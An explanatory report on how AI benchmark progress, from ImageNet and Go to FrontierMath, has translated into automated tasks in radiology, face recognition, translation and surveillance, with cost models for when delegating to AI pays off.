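# How benchmark progress in AI translates into new automatable tasks, including harmful ones

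## What do AI benchmarks measure, and when is a task automatable?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule. Researchers compare AI systems by running them on the same problems. Because the problems mostly stay the same from year to year, the best score at each date gives a rough history of the field. Since about 2012, scores have climbed fast in image recognition, games, speech, language, computer programming and mathematics. A system that passes a test of some skill may soon be able to do paid work that depends on that skill, or do harm with it.

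In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early report on harmful uses of AI, Brundage, Avin and colleagues treated then-recent gains on images and games as "early indicators" of AI's wider potential, including competence at tasks that matter for security. They cautioned that researchers often choose a problem because it is tractable, so fast progress on popular problems need not mean fast progress on others.

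Three questions follow for both harmless and harmful work. What do benchmark gains predict about which tasks AI will take over next? How do economists and forecasters measure that link, and how well have their methods worked? How do harmful uses grow out of skills that developers built for ordinary ones?

### ImageNet and the human baseline

ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million images that people sorted by hand into more than 20,000 categories. From 2010 its organisers ran a yearly contest on a subset of 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million images, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). Every team trained its system on the same pictures, and the organisers tested the systems on the same unseen ones. A system could offer five labels for each picture, and its answer counted as correct if any of them matched the official label. The organisers allowed five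 because a photograph often shows several things and the official label names only one.

The winning system in the 2010 ImageNet competition got 28.2% of the pictures wrong. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto cut the error to 16.4% with a large neural network, a program that learns from examples which features of a picture matter. The best error fell to 6.7% by 2014 and 2.25% by 2017. Brundage and colleagues described this as a rise from around 70% correct to 98% in half a decade, compared with 95% for humans. That slightly overstates the pace, since the 2010 and 2017 winners are seven years apart.

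Later claims that AI has reached "human level" on a test usually rest on a human baseline, which is the score people get when they take the test under the same rules as the machines. The ImageNet baseline, reported in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2014), is essentially one person's score. This annotator practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images at roughly one a minute and got 5.1% wrong. A second annotator, who had practised on only 100 images, got 12.0% wrong. On the 204 images that both people labelled, at least one of them was right in all but 2.4% of cases. Human accuracy could therefore be put anywhere from 88% to almost 98%, depending on how much practice people get and whether one person or two count as "human".

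The person and the machine also failed on different pictures. The person lost most points by missing fine distinctions (the categories include more than 120 breeds of dog) or forgetting that a category existed. The 2014 winner, a network called GoogLeNet, had trouble with colour-filtered photographs and with small or thin objects, whereas nobody in the human sample missed an object because it was small. A person and a machine can therefore have the same score but quite different abilities. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) described the first network to beat the human figure, with an error of 4.94%, but warned that this did not show machine vision beating human vision at recognising objects in general.

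By 2017 the best systems scored so high in the ImageNet contest that it barely separated them, and the organisers retired its classification track. Researchers call this saturation. Some of the remaining error came from the labels. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) reports that when crowd workers reviewed pictures that strong networks had got wrong, they accepted many of the networks' answers as correct. Counting those answers as right reduced one network's error from 6.44% to under 2%.

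Once a test is saturated, it can no longer measure progress, though progress may well continue. Researchers usually respond by writing a harder test, on which the same systems score badly, and scores start to climb again. Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), found that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate within months.

### The record from 2012 to 2026

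The table below gives one or two markers for each field. Its figures for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, come from the company's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Its account of the mathematics test follows *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位).

| Field | Test | Earlier result | Later result | Human figure | Source |
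|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | ImageNet | 83.6% (2012) | 97.75% (2017) | about 95% | *Introduction to Computer Vision* |
| Games | Atari, Go, Dota 2 | strong play at Atari games (2015) | strong play at Go (2016) and Dota 2 (2017) | – | Brundage and colleagues |
| Games | ARC-AGI-3, unfamiliar puzzle games | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5, 2026) | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | model beat it on 96% of levels | OpenAI |
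| Speech | no single test | – | part of widely used products by 2018 | – | Brundage and colleagues |
| Language | GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 87.7% (late 2024) | 96.0% (September 2026) | 81.2% | Stanford HAI; OpenAI |
| Coding | SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | about 60% of the human baseline (2024) | close to 100% of it (2025) | 100% by definition | Stanford HAI |
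| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0, work at a command line | 37.3% (GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026) | 57.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | – | OpenAI |
| Mathematics | FrontierMath Tier 4, research-level problems | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | hours to days per problem | 量子位 |

The near-100% figure in the SWE-bench row appears to be on Stanford HAI's scale, where human performance equals 100%. The best raw score on the leaderboard Stanford HAI consulted in February 2026 was 76.8%.

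The table also leans towards tasks that a computer can mark. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared four measures of ability and found that progress on three had sped up since 2024. That year, developers began to release "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, and these models improved two to three times as fast as the older kind. But the three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and Epoch AI doubts that the speed-up is as general as the headline result suggests.

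FrontierMath scores are hard to interpret without knowing how the benchmark works. Mathematicians wrote its problems from scratch and kept nearly all of them private so that they would not appear in a system's training data. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem in the full set takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The system submits a short program that returns the answer, and a computer marks it right or wrong. For Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, professors and postdoctoral researchers each spent weeks on a piece of research and reduced it to one question.

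When FrontierMath Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of it (Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gives 6.3%), and most leading models solved nothing. Fourteen months later GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. It also solved the one problem that no earlier system had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Jay Pantone, who wrote that problem, said that earlier systems had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own. Later that month a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 100% (LLM Reference, *FrontierMath Tier 4*).

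The scores at the start and end of that rise come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems; in Tier 4 it repaired twelve and removed seven. This probably changed the scores a good deal. On the old version, the record was 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and then 39.6% for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. On the corrected version, GPT-5.5 scored about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, though the two runs may have differed in other ways too. It is fairer to compare scores on the same version. GPT-5 Pro, a model from October 2025, scores 19.5% on the corrected problems, so the climb to 97.6% within a year is real but smaller than a start at 5% suggests.

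OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems in the original version, which could have given its models an advantage. In the one direct check, though, GPT-5.4 Pro did worse on the problems OpenAI could see, solving 25% of them and 55% of the others. That check did not cover Astra, a later model, but by then Anthropic, which had no such access, had reached 88% with Claude Fable 5.

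Epoch AI already has a harder benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős*, for which Adamczewski and Bloom picked 68 problems that mathematicians had not solved by August 2026. They gave five AI systems $300 of computing per problem. Astra solved two problems, and the other systems solved none. AI systems had by then settled several open problems elsewhere, but outsiders rarely learn how many attempts failed. *FrontierMath Erdős* fixes the problems and the budget in advance, so failed attempts are counted too.

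### From a score to an automatable task

A task is a unit of work with a recognisable result, such as drafting a contract clause. An occupation is a bundle of tasks. A lawyer drafts clauses but also interviews clients, negotiates, and decides when to settle, and a system that drafts well leaves most of that other work unchanged. The OECD's *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* notes that economists have moved from studying whole occupations to studying tasks because one technology affects the tasks within a job quite differently. The drawback, it adds, is that a modern economy contains thousands of tasks and most require several skills, so an advance in one skill may let AI do only part of a task.

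Automation replaces the human labour in a task, while augmentation speeds up a person who still does it. A model that drafts a legal clause automates the drafting if the firm sends the clause out as written, and augments it if a lawyer uses the draft as a starting point. Stanford HAI points out that most benchmarks test AI systems working alone, although in practice people often supervise and correct them. A benchmark score is therefore closer to evidence about automation, and researchers have to measure separately how much faster a lawyer works with the model.

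People often confuse four things about an AI system: whether it scores well on a test, whether it can do the task, whether it is cheap and reliable enough to use, and whether it is in use.

A benchmark score depends on the set-up as well as the model. Astra scored 99.9% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 when run with additional software that suited the model. With the organisers' standard software it scored 62.7%, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Test conditions can also differ from those of the real task. Stanford HAI reports that robots succeed at 89.4% of manipulation problems in a software simulation but at 12% of household tasks. The OECD says that even AI researchers cannot tell from benchmark results alone how a system will perform in real situations.

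A system that can do a task may still cost more than it saves. Suppose a person does the task for *w* dollars, an AI attempt costs *a*, checking the result costs *k*, and a share *p* of attempts are good enough. If the check catches every failure and a person then redoes the work, the average cost with AI is

*a* + *k* + (1 − *p*)*w*,

which is below *w* only when *a* + *k* is less than *pw*. Take a job worth $30 of someone's time, and an AI that charges $1 and succeeds two times in three, which was about the rate Stanford HAI found for agents (systems that take many steps on their own, using tools such as a browser) on structured tests in early 2026. With a $5 check the average cost is $16. If checking amounts to doing the job again, at $30, the average cost is $41 and the firm is better off without the AI. A task is automatable when AI does it well enough, and cheaply enough with checking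 included, to replace the human labour.

The price of the model hardly matters in this example, but for small tasks it can decide whether the task is automatable. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026) put GPT-6.1 Sol one point below Astra on its overall index, at $0.72 per task compared with Astra's $3.26. For a task worth $2 of labour, at the same success rate as in the example, the AI and the check together must cost less than $1.33. Astra would cost too much, but GPT-6.1 Sol could be cheap enough, though the two models are almost equally capable. So tasks can become automatable because prices fall, even in a month when the best score barely moves.

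A system may be able to do a task without anyone using it. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) puts organisational adoption of AI at 88%, but that figure counts organisations, each of which may use AI for only one of its many tasks. Driverless taxis are a clearer case of automation in use. Waymo was running about 450,000 trips a week in five American cities, with off-site staff who could take over. Those cities mostly have good weather, and the same cars may be able to drive in other places where no one has deployed them. Law, cost and ethical objections can all keep a capable system out of use, so the OECD offers its ratings as a guide to what AI could technically do and doesn't use them to predict whether AI will replace workers.

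## What did the gains on images, speech, translation and games lead to?

Between 2015 and 2018, AI systems matched or beat human scores on well-known tests of image recognition, speech recognition and translation, and beat the best human Go players. Enough time has passed to see which work tasks changed afterwards and how long the changes took.

### Radiology

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". Radiologists interpret X-rays and other scans. Hinton had helped build the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, and by 2015 such networks had passed the human score on it. A scan is also a digital picture, with a diagnosis as its label, so Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years. He added that "It might be 10 years", according to The New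 Republic.

In 2017 researchers released CheXNet, a network trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, which detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI. About three-quarters of them were for radiology, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology*.

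Meanwhile, the number of radiologists grew. Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, had 30,723 enrolled in 2014 and 36,024 in 2023, a rise of 17.3% (Imaging Technology News, 2024). The economist Christoph Herpfer, interviewed in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), puts the growth over the past ten years closer to 10%. Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. The American College of Radiology says the volume of scans has grown faster than the number of people to read them. In 2025 Hinton said he had been talking only about image analysis.

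Even that narrower forecast has only partly come true. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, published in September 2025, tested radiologists and AI models on 50 difficult cases. Qualified radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45%, and the best general-purpose AI model, GPT-5, about 30%. GPT-5 did worst on CT scans, at 22%. Soon afterwards, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, from the same team at CRASH Lab, reported 51% for that newer model. A revised version of the test has 200 cases, takes account of how confident each answer is and accepts "I don't know". Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 on it and the best of 16 models 758, The Decoder reports. The gap is closing, but the researchers chose cases that radiologists themselves find hard, so the scores are weak evidence of how models do on routine scans.

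The specialised products do well on routine scans, but each one usually looks for a single condition in a single type of image. Mousa reports that about 60% of them deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which make up a minority of the scans that American hospitals perform. Gains on a benchmark can also fail to transfer, or carry over to tasks outside it. The products' accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital that did not supply the training data, partly because hospitals use different equipment. Of the products in 2024 whose makers disclosed the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital.

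A good score can also fail to help because the software changes how doctors read scans. In the 1990s companies sold programs that marked suspicious spots on mammograms (breast X-rays), and in trials doctors read more accurately with them. By 2010 doctors used such programs on about 74% of American mammograms. But in a study of 430,000 mammograms from ordinary practice, clinics that had adopted the software performed 20% more biopsies and found no more cancers. An experiment in 2004 suggests one reason. Specialists who read films with the computer's marks found barely half of the cancers, while a second group who read the same films without the marks found 68%. Many of the doctors seem to have taken the lack of a mark to mean there was no cancer.

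Modern software has done much better in ordinary use. Swedish researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. With it, AI assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and highlighted suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) found that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with the same rate of false alarms. AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Ten years after Hinton's forecast, AI had taken over much of the second reader's work, but a radiologist still looked at every mammogram.

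American law and insurance help keep radiologists reading scans. Medicare pays for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover a diagnosis made by software alone, because one fault could harm many patients. IDx-DR, one of the few products the FDA allows to work without a doctor, checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. It accepts only clear photographs of adults with no earlier diagnosis of the disease, and refers everyone else to a specialist. Its maker provides liability cover.

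If all these barriers fell and AI did all the reading, the same radiologists could handle about 1.56 times as many scans. A study of staff radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. Without the reading, each scan would take 64% of the former time (1/0.64 ≈ 1.56). Demand could grow enough to match. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists got faster, and the number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. The 36% figure is old, though, and far too low for the many radiologists who now read scans from home all day, so their jobs are much more exposed to automation than the average suggests.

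### Face recognition

Police and border agencies adopted the same kind of neural network with fewer obstacles. The US standards institute, NIST, regularly tests how well software can match a photograph of a person to another photograph of them in a large database. Developers never see the test photographs, which numbered 26.6 million in 2018. Searches failed 5% of the time in 2010, 4% in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018, according to NIST (2018). All the top programs in 2018 used convolutional neural networks, the design that won the ImageNet contest in 2012.

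The 0.2% figure applies to good portrait photographs. In the same year, NIST found that for at least 10% of images, mostly old or poor ones, the software's confidence was so low that a person had to judge the match. A year later that share was at least 5%. Patrick Grother, who runs the tests, said in June 2026 that accuracy is close to 100% only with a recent algorithm, a recent and unaltered photograph and a fairly clear view of the face. According to a summary of his talk by Liguori (2026) in *Benchmarking and Evaluation*, twins and look-alikes still cause errors, and error rates range from about 1 in 16,000 for some groups of people to 1 in 72 for others.

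Street cameras rarely provide such photographs. *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* (Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher, 2025) points to masks, rain, blur and odd angles, and argues that accuracy falls as the database grows. It cites the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in 2020 after software matched him to a poor surveillance image.

London has the fullest record of live facial recognition in use. In 2016 the Metropolitan Police first tried cameras that compare passers-by with a watchlist, and it has used them in regular operations since 2020 (South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*). Independent reviewers of the early trials could confirm only eight of 42 matches. The force now reports 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in a year, and more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024 (Metropolitan Police's *Met wins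 judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*). These are the force's own figures, and they leave out wanted people the cameras missed. Officers review every alert before they act. In an earlier report, eight of ten false alerts involved Black people, a sample the force called very small (BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*).

No police force ever employed enough people to compare three million faces with a watchlist. Cheap face recognition therefore made a new kind of surveillance possible, whereas AI in radiology took over part of an existing job. Checking the results also takes little work, because an officer looks only at the few faces the software flags.

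American immigration agents use face recognition on people they stop. Their phone app, Mobile Fortify, draws on government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, and agents have used it on protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). NIST used about one forty-fifth as many images in 2018. The privacy group EPIC (2025) objects that people cannot opt out, that the government keeps the data for 15 years, and that agents can reportedly treat a match as decisive even when other evidence contradicts it. If agents do this, they skip the check that London's low error rate depends on.

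A 2025 study in *Nature* by Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues tried to measure how much computer-vision research ends up in surveillance. It covered more than 19,000 papers from a leading computer-vision conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. The team read a random sample of 100 papers and 100 patents by hand, partly because many papers on detecting "objects" turn out to be about people. They found that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people's faces and bodies, their daily activities, or the homes and streets they use. The number of papers that fed into surveillance-related patents rose fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s, according to Nature Asia's *コンピュータービジョンの研究が監視技術にどのように活用されているか* (2025).

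The study is good evidence that surveillance is a mainstream use of this research, but it cannot show how much surveillance resulted. Software that extracts data about people can also be used in a fitness app or in a driverless car to avoid pedestrians. A patent shows that someone saw a use, but most patents never become products. The conference also grew a great deal over those decades, which accounts for some of the fivefold rise.

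### Speech and translation

The best-known milestone in speech recognition came in 2016, when a Microsoft system got 5.8% of the words wrong in recorded telephone calls between strangers, compared with 5.9% for professional transcribers (Xiong et al., *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*). As with ImageNet, the human error rate varied between measurements. Saon and colleagues at IBM measured it on the same test a few months later and got 5.1%.

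People were already dictating messages to their phones before the milestone. A wrong word in a text message does little harm, and the sender can see and correct it.

Paid transcription changed more slowly. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has for years projected that the number of medical transcriptionists, who type up doctors' dictated notes, will fall, partly because of speech recognition. Much of the remaining work is correcting machine drafts. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested systems from five large companies on interviews with Americans and found that they got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. A later system, OpenAI's Whisper, made far fewer mistakes, but *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) found that in about 1% of recordings it added whole phrases that nobody had spoken. These additions are hard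 to spot without listening to the recording again, which costs nearly as much as transcribing it.

Intelligence agencies had less reason to worry about accuracy. In 2015 The Intercept, an American news site, reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden. In the documents, which dated from about a decade earlier, analysts at the US National Security Agency welcomed software that turned intercepted calls into rough, searchable text. A transcript full of errors can still help an analyst find the relevant call, so speech recognition was useful for surveillance long before it matched a professional transcriber.

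Machine translation improved at about the same time. In 2016 Google moved its translation service to neural networks and reported 60% fewer errors on average than with its previous system. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018), Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft claimed parity with professional translators on Chinese news, but their judges rated sentences one at a time. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Läubli, Sennrich and Volk asked professional translators to rate whole documents, and the translators preferred the human versions. Some errors show up only across sentences, such as translating the same term in two different ways.

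AI seems to have affected translators' jobs more than radiologists' jobs. In *Lost in Translation* (2025), Frey and Llanos-Paredes compared 695 local labour markets in the United States between 2010 and 2023. Where the use of Google Translate rose by one percentage point more, the number of translators grew by about 0.7 points less. They estimate that employers would otherwise have created about 28,000 more translator jobs. Still, NPR's Planet Money reported in 2024 that the number of American interpreters and translators had grown by 11% since 2020. Interpreters work with live speech, so the combined figure may hide a weaker market for written translation.

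Pay may be a better measure of the effect on translators. When the Society of Authors, a British union for writers and translators, surveyed its members in January 2024, 36% of the translators said they had lost work to generative AI, and 43% said it had lowered their income. Members who had lost work were probably more likely to answer. Still, the results fit translators' reports that agencies now often pay less for correcting a machine's draft than they used to pay for a translation. Translators who do this work keep their jobs but earn less per page. As in radiology, regulators have kept some work for people. A 2024 US health department rule required hospitals to have a qualified human translator review machine translations of critical documents.

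### From Go to protein structures and air combat

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo had begun by studying records of human games. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports that its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to nil.

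AlphaGo Zero learned by self-play reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning a system tries actions, receives a score, and adjusts itself to score better. In self-play its opponent is a copy of itself, which improves at the same rate, so the system always has a well-matched opponent. For each position on the board, AlphaGo Zero's neural network produces a probability *p* for every possible move and a forecast *v* of the result, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. The program uses these to look some moves ahead, and this search gives it a better set of probabilities, *π*. It plays the game out and records the actual result, *z*. Then it adjusts the network to reduce

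(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*,

where the sum runs over the possible moves. The first term is small when the network forecasts the result correctly. The second is small when the network's own choice of moves agrees with the choice it reached by looking ahead. A better network makes the search better, and the better search then gives the network better moves to learn from.

Skill at Go was of no use outside the game, but DeepMind could reuse the method wherever a computer could play out an attempt and score it with little computation. In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (2022), Fawzi and colleagues turned the search for ways to multiply matrices (tables of numbers) into a one-player game that gave better scores for using fewer steps. Their system, AlphaTensor, found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices in 47 multiplications, in an arithmetic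 that uses only 0 and 1. The best earlier method, from 1969, took 49. A related system found faster routines for sorting short lists, and programmers added them to a widely used standard software library. The improvement was largest for very short lists and under 2% for long ones.

AlphaFold, DeepMind's best-known success in science, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. In a 2020 contest on proteins whose shapes laboratories had worked out but not yet published, its median score was 92.4 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory methods. AlphaFold drew less on DeepMind's work on Go than people often assume. It learned from about 170,000 known structures that biologists had spent decades determining, and it did not use self-play. Like AlphaGo, it had a clear score to aim at and the backing of a company with a great deal of computing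 power. AlphaFold took over much of the work of obtaining a first model of a protein's shape. Biologists still do experiments to confirm the details and find out what the protein does.

The military successors are closer to the original method. In August 2020 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest in simulated air combat. A program that Heron Systems, a small company, had trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The rules helped the program, which always knew exactly where the other aircraft was and took head-on shots that pilots may not attempt in training. AI first flew a modified F-16 in December 2022. In September 2023, about three years after the simulated contest, it fought practice dogfights in the air against a crewed F-16, with safety pilots aboard who never had to take over. Use in war requires much more than flying skill,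 including a decision on whether a machine may fire at all.

Drone racing shows how engineers get from a simulator to the physical world. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann et al., 2023) describes Swift, a system trained with reinforcement learning to fly through a series of gates in simulation. The researchers then flew the real drone for a short time, measured where its flight differed from the simulation, and trained Swift further with those corrections. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. It knew the track in advance, flew indoors in steady light, and could not recover from a crash, which human pilots can sometimes do. Swift trained against the clock rather than through self-play, but like AlphaGo it had an accurate simulator that took little compute to run.

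### Which gains carried over quickly

In these cases, the delay between a benchmark gain and practical use depended more on the consequences of an error, and who bears them, than on the size of the gain. Dictation and rough translation reached the public before they matched people on any test, because users could put up with mistakes. Police in London were using face recognition regularly within two years of NIST's 0.2% result. In radiology, a good score came in 2017 but a large randomised trial ended only in 2026, and a doctor, a hospital and an insurer are all liable when the software misses a tumour.

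People who use AI for surveillance are often not the ones harmed by its errors. A radiologist who trusts a wrong answer may face a lawsuit, but when an immigration agent trusts a wrong match, most of the harm falls on the person stopped. This may be why harmful or contested uses arrived at least as early as benign ones. The National Security Agency was searching rough transcripts in the mid-2000s, and the simulated dogfight and AlphaFold's contest result came within four months of each other in 2020. Brundage and colleagues warned in 2018 that face recognition and navigation could be used in autonomous weapons. Weapons are a partial exception, though, because an air force, like a hospital, loses something valuable when its system fails, and it tests accordingly.

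## Which features of a task make it likely to be automated next?

Radiology, face recognition and Go differ as tasks, as well as in who is harmed by a mistake. Several authors have tried to identify which kinds of task suit AI, to help predict what it will automate next. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues considered a task promising if it has an exact mathematical model or simulation, if researchers can quickly see whether they are making progress, if there are plentiful records of people doing it successfully, or if it does not need common sense or a broad understanding of the world.

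The list joins its four features with "or", so each one counts in a task's favour separately. Go has all of them. AlphaFold had no exact simulation of protein folding to train in, but many known structures and a clear score made up for that. Driving also produces plenty of records, but a driver has to guess what a child at the roadside will do next, and simulators copy people badly. Driverless taxis took much longer to arrive than Go programs, and they still run in only some cities.

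The fourth feature has held up least well. Companies have since trained language models on enormous amounts of text, and the models have picked up much of the everyday knowledge that earlier systems lacked. That text includes examples of almost every kind of work people do in writing, so the third feature made up for the lack of the fourth.

Brundage and colleagues warned that researchers prefer tractable problems, and benchmark progress is also biased toward tasks that are easy to score. A benchmark needs a scoring rule, which is much easier to write for a sum or a computer program than for a eulogy or a decision to dismiss someone. Quick feedback makes a task easier to test and to improve at, so benchmark scores will tend to rise faster than AI's ability at ordinary work.

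### Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's rubric

Two months earlier, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell had published a longer list in *Science*. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where Mitchell worked, they drew up 21 criteria and discussed eight in detail. Gizmodo explained those eight, and the table compares them with the situation in late 2026.

| A task suits machine learning if... | How the criterion has held up |
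|---|---|
| it turns well-defined inputs into well-defined outputs | Matters less: language models accept loosely worded requests |
| large digital sets of examples exist or someone can create them | Still helps, but practice can replace examples where a computer can mark the attempts |
| it gives clear feedback, with definable goals and measures | Has held up best |
| it needs no long chains of reasoning that draw on varied knowledge or common sense | Out of date: AI systems now write long proofs |
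| nobody needs a detailed explanation of the decision | Matters less: models can explain an answer, though perhaps not how they reached it |
| users can tolerate errors and need no provably correct answer | Reversed where a computer can check the answer, still true elsewhere |
| the thing to learn does not change quickly | Still helps, though models can now look up recent facts |
| it needs no special dexterity, physical skill or mobility | Has held up: robots manage 12% of household tasks |

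The fourth and sixth criteria failed because AI training changed. Wladawsky-Berger (2018) explains that machine learning had until then succeeded mostly through training on very large sets of carefully labelled examples, such as pictures marked "cat" or "not cat". Such a system is usually right but cannot work through a long argument, so in 2017 it made sense to count a need for provably correct answers against a task.

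Economists have long used rubrics to judge which tasks could be automated. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Suitability for Machine Learning Rubric* has 23 criteria, and researchers used it to score every task in O\*NET, the US government database that describes occupations by their tasks, abilities and skills. In a review of such methods, Epoch AI called the rubric potentially better than earlier work, which extrapolated from experts' guesses about whole occupations. It also found that most of these methods rate what is possible in principle and neglect cost, often fail to distinguish full from partial automation, and rank tasks without estimating when they will be automated.

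### Verifiable tasks

In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argues that the best guide to whether AI will automate a task is whether the task is verifiable, meaning that someone, often a computer, can check the result quickly and reliably. In the 1980s, the best guide to whether a computer would take over a job was whether a programmer could write down the rules for it, as with typing or bookkeeping. AI developers instead set an objective, and training searches for a network that meets it. For training, a system must also be able to restart the task and attempt it a great many times.

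Developers have relied heavily on tasks whose results a computer can check to train the reasoning models they have released since 2024. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of programming problem once in 50 attempts. In 1,000 attempts, it produces about 20 working programs. A computer identifies these by running tests, so nobody has to write an example solution, and training makes the steps that led to them more likely. The model then succeeds more often, which gives the next round of training more successes to learn from.

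If a task has no automatic check, Karpathy sees only weaker ways to automate it, such as imitating examples or hoping that skill will carry over from other tasks. Creative work, strategic work, and tasks that combine real-world knowledge with common sense should therefore lag behind mathematics and code.

Checking matters both in training and in use, and a task can be easy to check at one stage and hard at the other. Developers can train a radiology program on old scans for which a later biopsy settled the diagnosis. When the program reads a new scan, nobody knows the answer yet, and the obvious check is to have a radiologist read it too. Code is easy to check at both stages if someone has written good tests.

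### The cost of checking

The cost of the check in use largely decides whether handing a task to AI saves money. With *w* for the human cost, *a* for the AI attempt, *k* for the check and *p* for the success rate, as before, delegating pays when

*p* > (*a* + *k*)/*w*.

Suppose a task takes a person an hour, which costs $40, and an AI run costs $2. If checking the AI's work takes the same person ten minutes, the check costs $6.67, and delegating saves money on average when the AI succeeds more than 22% of the time. If the check takes 40 minutes, it costs $26.67, and the AI has to succeed more than 72% of the time.

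The model leaves out undetected errors. Suppose the AI succeeds four times in five and the ten-minute check misses one failure in ten. One run in 50 delivers a bad result that nobody notices. If each of those results costs the firm more than about $1,200, doing the work by hand is cheaper, at least if the person would never have made such a mistake. Users who do not bear the consequences of errors, as in much surveillance, can ignore these losses. The model also leaves out the time that a flawed draft may still save.

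Another omission is the cost of setting up the system, which was the main obstacle in an MIT study of computer vision. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines which tasks American firms could profitably automate with the technology. In one example, five bakers at a small bakery spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. A camera system might do this, but it would save only about $14,000 a year in wages, far less than it would cost to build and maintain. Across the economy, tasks worth automating made up only 23% of the pay for work that computer vision could do (Fortune, 2024). The study projected that, even if costs halved every year, machines would not be cheaper than workers at half of these tasks until 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2024).

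The 23% figure is out of date because it assumed that firms adapt a system to each task, and a bakery can now rent a general model that reads photographs. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, presents a fuller model. It covers 420 vision tasks from O\*NET and draws on a survey of 3,778 workers and experts, partly about how accurate AI would need to be at each task. Good accuracy is often cheap, but going from good to nearly perfect can cost many times more, so the cheapest choice is often to have AI do part of a task and a person do the rest. For firms that build their own systems, about 11% of the pay for vision tasks was worth automating, mostly through partial automation. The share rose sharply when many firms could share one system. The two studies use different models, so the difference between 23% and 11% does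 not mean that automation had become less attractive since 2024.

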